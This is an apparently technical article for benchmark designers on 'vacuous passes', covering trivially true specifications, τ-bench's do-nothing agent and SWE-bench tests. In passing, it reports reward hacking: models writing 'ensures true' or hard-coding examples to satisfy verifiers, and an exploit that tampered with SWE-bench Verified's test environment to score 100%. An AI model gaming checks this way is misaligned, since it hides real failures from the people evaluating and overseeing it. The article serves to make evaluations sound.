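Empty specifications can also distort comparisons between systems. When both systems used GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0% of the files from AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was provably always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. AutoVerus's 3.6-point lead may be due entirely to specifications that were easier to prove.

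### Examples that the verifier has to prove

A small change to the chatbot's prompt would have exposed most of its missing postconditions. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) also give the model a few examples of correct results, but write them as `assert` statements, which Dafny has to prove. When a test calls a method, Dafny reasons only from the method's specification, so it can't prove an assertion that depends on a missing postcondition.

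Suppose a test calls the maximum program on [5, 3, 7] and asserts that the result is 7. If the postcondition is missing, or guarantees only that the result is at least 0, Dafny cannot prove the assertion and the file fails to verify. If the postcondition guarantees that the result is in the list and that no element is larger, Dafny can prove the assertion, though it sometimes needs a hint.

Faria and colleagues gave models 110 small Dafny programs with an English description and such tests, and asked for the specifications and proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% within eight rounds. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications with expert ones by hand and found 96.4% equivalent. Of the four exceptions, one had a postcondition that was too strict, three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description excluded, and none had a weak postcondition.

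The code in this study already existed, and the programs were short, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks. In 7 of Opus 4.5's 165 failed attempts, the program verified and only the assertions revealed a weak or missing postcondition. The assertions would not catch a model that hard-coded the examples into its specification ("if the list is [5, 3, 7], the result is 7"), unless some of the examples were hidden from it.

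*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models also wrote mostly faithful specifications for C programs. Their preconditions and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the programs verified. A system that keeps only verified answers may therefore discard many faithful specifications whose proofs were too hard.

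### Training on the verifier's verdict

Reinforcement learning can train models to favor specifications that prove too little. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. An answer earns 0.05 if the software can extract it, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn the full 0.50, while a serious specification whose proof fails would earn 0.20. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward to an answer that contains `ensures true` or `requires false`.

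To discourage specifications that are weak in less obvious ways, the reward includes up to 0.50 for the share of known wrong answers that the specification rejects. One example is a maximum program that returns −1 on an empty list, with four known wrong answers: 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires only that no element be larger than the result rejects just the 3. Also requiring the result to be in the list rules out 14 and 100, which raises this part of the reward from 0.125 to 0.375.

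With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong answers on a benchmark it had not trained on, up from 18.2%. The share of its answers that passed verification also rose, to 10.4%.

The reward for verification is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed it for a smaller model, the model's specifications rejected more wrong answers, but fewer of the specifications verified. A postcondition that is always false would reject every answer, right or wrong, and no program that returns a result could satisfy it unless the precondition were also impossible. The proof would then succeed, but the specification would reject nothing because it would apply to no input.

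## Empty answers counted as solved

The simplest vacuous pass comes from an answer that does nothing. Such an answer can pass whenever a task's correct result looks the same as its starting point. These tasks are common in benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs using tools such as a database or a web browser. In a July 2025 audit that also covered KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that returns an empty answer passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used customer service benchmark.

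### A refund that the agent should refuse

The software company Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, with 50 tasks for an airline and 115 for a retailer. In each task, the agent chats with a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the correct state and include in its messages any facts that the task requires.

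In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A refusal changes nothing in the database, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The task also lists no required facts. An agent that immediately ends the conversation therefore passes without looking up the booking, reading the policy or answering the customer.

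When a task has no required facts, the check on the agent's messages always passes, just as Python's `all` returns True for an empty list. An agent that cancels the ticket still fails the check on the database.

### Doing nothing against real models

The do-nothing agent's 38% is 19 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared, scored 35%. The problem is much smaller in the retail tasks, where Zhu and colleagues put the do-nothing score at 6%.

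Newer models did not all beat the do-nothing agent either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on the airline tasks with the same agent software, and at least seven scored below 38%:

| Agent | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 22 |
| Does nothing | 38% | 19 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 30% | 15 |
| o3 Medium | 20% | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 5 |

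DeepSeek R1 passed only 5 tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an empty answer passes, assuming both studies scored them the same way. Unless those runs broke down for technical reasons, it probably made changes it should have refused to make. These 19 tasks therefore test whether an agent can hold back only if it sometimes acts, since an agent that never acts passes all of them.

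τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that passes every task half the time scores 50% on one attempt but only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, on four. The do-nothing agent behaves identically each time, so it scores 38% for any k. A measure meant to reward reliability thus makes it look better and better beside real models.

### What has changed since

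Sierra has revised the benchmark twice, as τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the latest version corrects wrong expected actions, removes ambiguities and tightens the evaluation criteria, partly in response to an audit from Amazon. The announcement does not mention empty answers. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys, and recommends a version without them.

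The scoring rule itself seems to be unchanged. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses airline tasks from τ²-bench, describes the published score as the product of the same two conditions. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict does not affect the score. Under this rule, an empty answer still passes any task that requires no database changes and no stated facts.

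### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues used τ-bench as a leading example for their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for benchmark designers. It rests on two equivalences:

ability ⇔ success ⇔ pass.

Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check passes an answer if and only if the agent solved the task. A wrong software repair that passes weak tests violates outcome validity.

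The checklist paper classifies τ-bench's fault inconsistently. Its introduction presents the fault as a failure of task validity, but its findings list it under outcome validity, and its detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks on every task validity item.

Whether the do-nothing agent's pass violates task validity or outcome validity depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave a non-refundable ticket alone, the agent succeeds without knowing any ticket rules, which violates task validity. If the task is to tell the customer that a refund is impossible, the agent passes without doing it, which violates outcome validity. The second reading is more useful to a designer because it suggests a repair, which is to check what the agent told the customer.

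Several items on the checklist bear on vacuous passes:

- The expected answer is complex enough that an agent cannot guess it.
- The expected final state is complex enough that trivial changes do not produce it.
- The test inputs affect the output, which was the problem with some KernelBench tasks.
- End-to-end tests exercise all the relevant parts of the code.
- The designers investigate odd results, such as agents that succeed only on hard tasks.
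- The published results include a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

The last item takes the least work, and it can reveal a fault nobody suspects. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met it, with a search engine as the trivial agent. None of the ten had published the score of an agent that does nothing.

### Tests that fail before the repair

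SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, guards against empty answers. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have already dealt with, so a reference repair exists. Each task must have at least one "fail-to-pass" test, which fails on the original code and passes after the reference repair. An empty patch leaves the original code in place, so it must fail this test. "Pass-to-pass" tests, which pass both before and after the reference repair, check that a patch does not break anything else.

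Suppose a function `average` crashes on an empty list and on a list with missing values (`None` in Python). The reference repair returns 0 for an empty list and ignores missing values. The fail-to-pass test requires `average([])` to be 0, and the pass-to-pass test requires `average([2, 4])` to be 3. No test includes a missing value.

| Patch | `average([])` | `average([2, 4])` | Verdict | `average([2, None, 4])`, untested |
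|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Crashes | 3 | Fail | Crashes |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail | 0 |
| Handles only the empty list | 0 | 3 | Pass | Crashes |
| Counts missing values as 0 | 0 | 3 | Pass | 2 |
| Reference repair | 0 | 3 | Pass | 3 |

The guard shows only that the tests fail when the whole repair is missing. Here, one partial repair and one wrong repair still pass.

Zhu and colleagues describe a real case from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its functions fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the task was to make it handle missing values. In the test, x and y are missing in the same rows. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The patch passed, but it would fail on data in which only a y value is missing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a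 study of automatically written checks, cites an earlier audit that found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted wrong patches.

They also try a finer version of the guard, based on the same idea as mutation testing. Besides the reference repair and an empty patch, they submit the reference repair with one of its added lines removed. In the `average` example, removing the line that ignores missing values would produce the partial repair, which would pass and reveal the gap in the tests. A person has to examine each unexpected verdict.

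A fail-to-pass test would not have caught the serial loop in the parallel sum, because the loop computes the correct total. The rule also doesn't apply directly to τ-bench's refund task, where a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so no test of the database can fail before the refusal and pass after it.

### Running a null baseline

A null baseline is the score of an empty or do-nothing answer. The designer submits such an answer for every task, scores it with the same software used for the models, and records how many tasks pass and which ones. For a repair benchmark the answer is an empty patch, and for a conversation it is an agent that stops immediately. Each pass needs an explanation, which may be a bug in the check or a task in which doing nothing is right.

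*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in WildClawBench. An agent had to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file. The benchmark gave the empty submission a perfect score, although its own validity check had marked it as invalid.

Testing a benchmark with only one kind of empty answer may not be enough. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records. An empty data file with tidy metadata and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, because the check graded the metadata and log but not the records. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct one. In τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, slightly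 more than the do-nothing agent, because some tasks require only a short piece of text such as "4".

The simplest way to report a null baseline is as an extra row in the table of results. Another is to rescale the scores. If s is a model's score and b is the baseline, both as fractions, the rescaled score is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 airline tasks, or 54%. An empty answer passes 19 of them. If Opus passed all 19, it passed 8 of the other 31, or 26%, which is its adjusted score, (0.54 − 0.38) / 0.62. If it failed all 19, it passed 27 of the other 31, or 87%. The total is the same in both cases, so it is better to report the two groups of tasks separately.

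*WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, counts some empty answers as solved. In 122 of its 690 tasks, the right decision is to take no action, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting is not met. Two of the agents it tested scored 43% and 16% overall. They scored 75% and 77% on the tasks that require no action, but 36% and 2% on the others. If an empty answer passes all 122 tasks, an agent that always gives one would score 17.7% overall, more than the weaker of the two agents.

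Some recent benchmarks publish a baseline of this kind. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds it into the score. If an agent delivers no prediction for an item, the benchmark substitutes an uninformative answer, such as an empty string or a random label. It then reports the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score that the agent closes, so an agent that delivers nothing gets about zero. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, publishes the scores of a script that presses random keys. An early run of the script passed several checks too easily, and the designers tightened, replaced or dropped four of them.

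Designers can also apply the idea to each check as they write it. *Veritas* has a language model write the checks and requests a new one if the first accepts a starting state known to be wrong. A benchmark on which a do-nothing agent scores zero can still have other faults. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that such an agent would not have found, which interfered with the test environment to score 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task.

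### Evidence that the agent refused

Removing every task that an empty answer passes would lower the null baseline to zero, but it would also remove the tasks that test whether an agent knows when to refuse. This ability is important in customer service, and the low scores on τ-bench suggest that many models lacked it. A benchmark can instead keep these tasks and require evidence that the agent recognised the problem.

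WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, expected the answer "N/A" for impossible tasks, but the language model judging the answers also accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of web agents, requires the agent to return "N/A" when a task is impossible. An agent that returns nothing therefore fails those tasks, but one that answers "N/A" to every task still passes them.

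ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a revision of WebArena, requires the agent to state what kind of operation it performed and choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied". An agent could still guess the status, but a correct status is better evidence than "N/A". For the refund task, a comparable check would require the agent to have looked up the booking and told the customer that the ticket is non-refundable.

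*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) measures this ability separately. It makes ordinary tasks impossible by removing a tool they depend on, then records whether the agent stops. The best of nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases. The labels need checking too, because GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of the supposedly impossible tasks.

An agent that always gives up would get a perfect score if every task were impossible, so a benchmark also needs possible tasks that look similar. A designer could give each agent the refund request twice, once with a refundable ticket and once with a non-refundable one, and count the pair as solved only if both results are right. An agent that does nothing would fail on the refundable ticket, and one that cancels every booking would fail on the non-refundable one.
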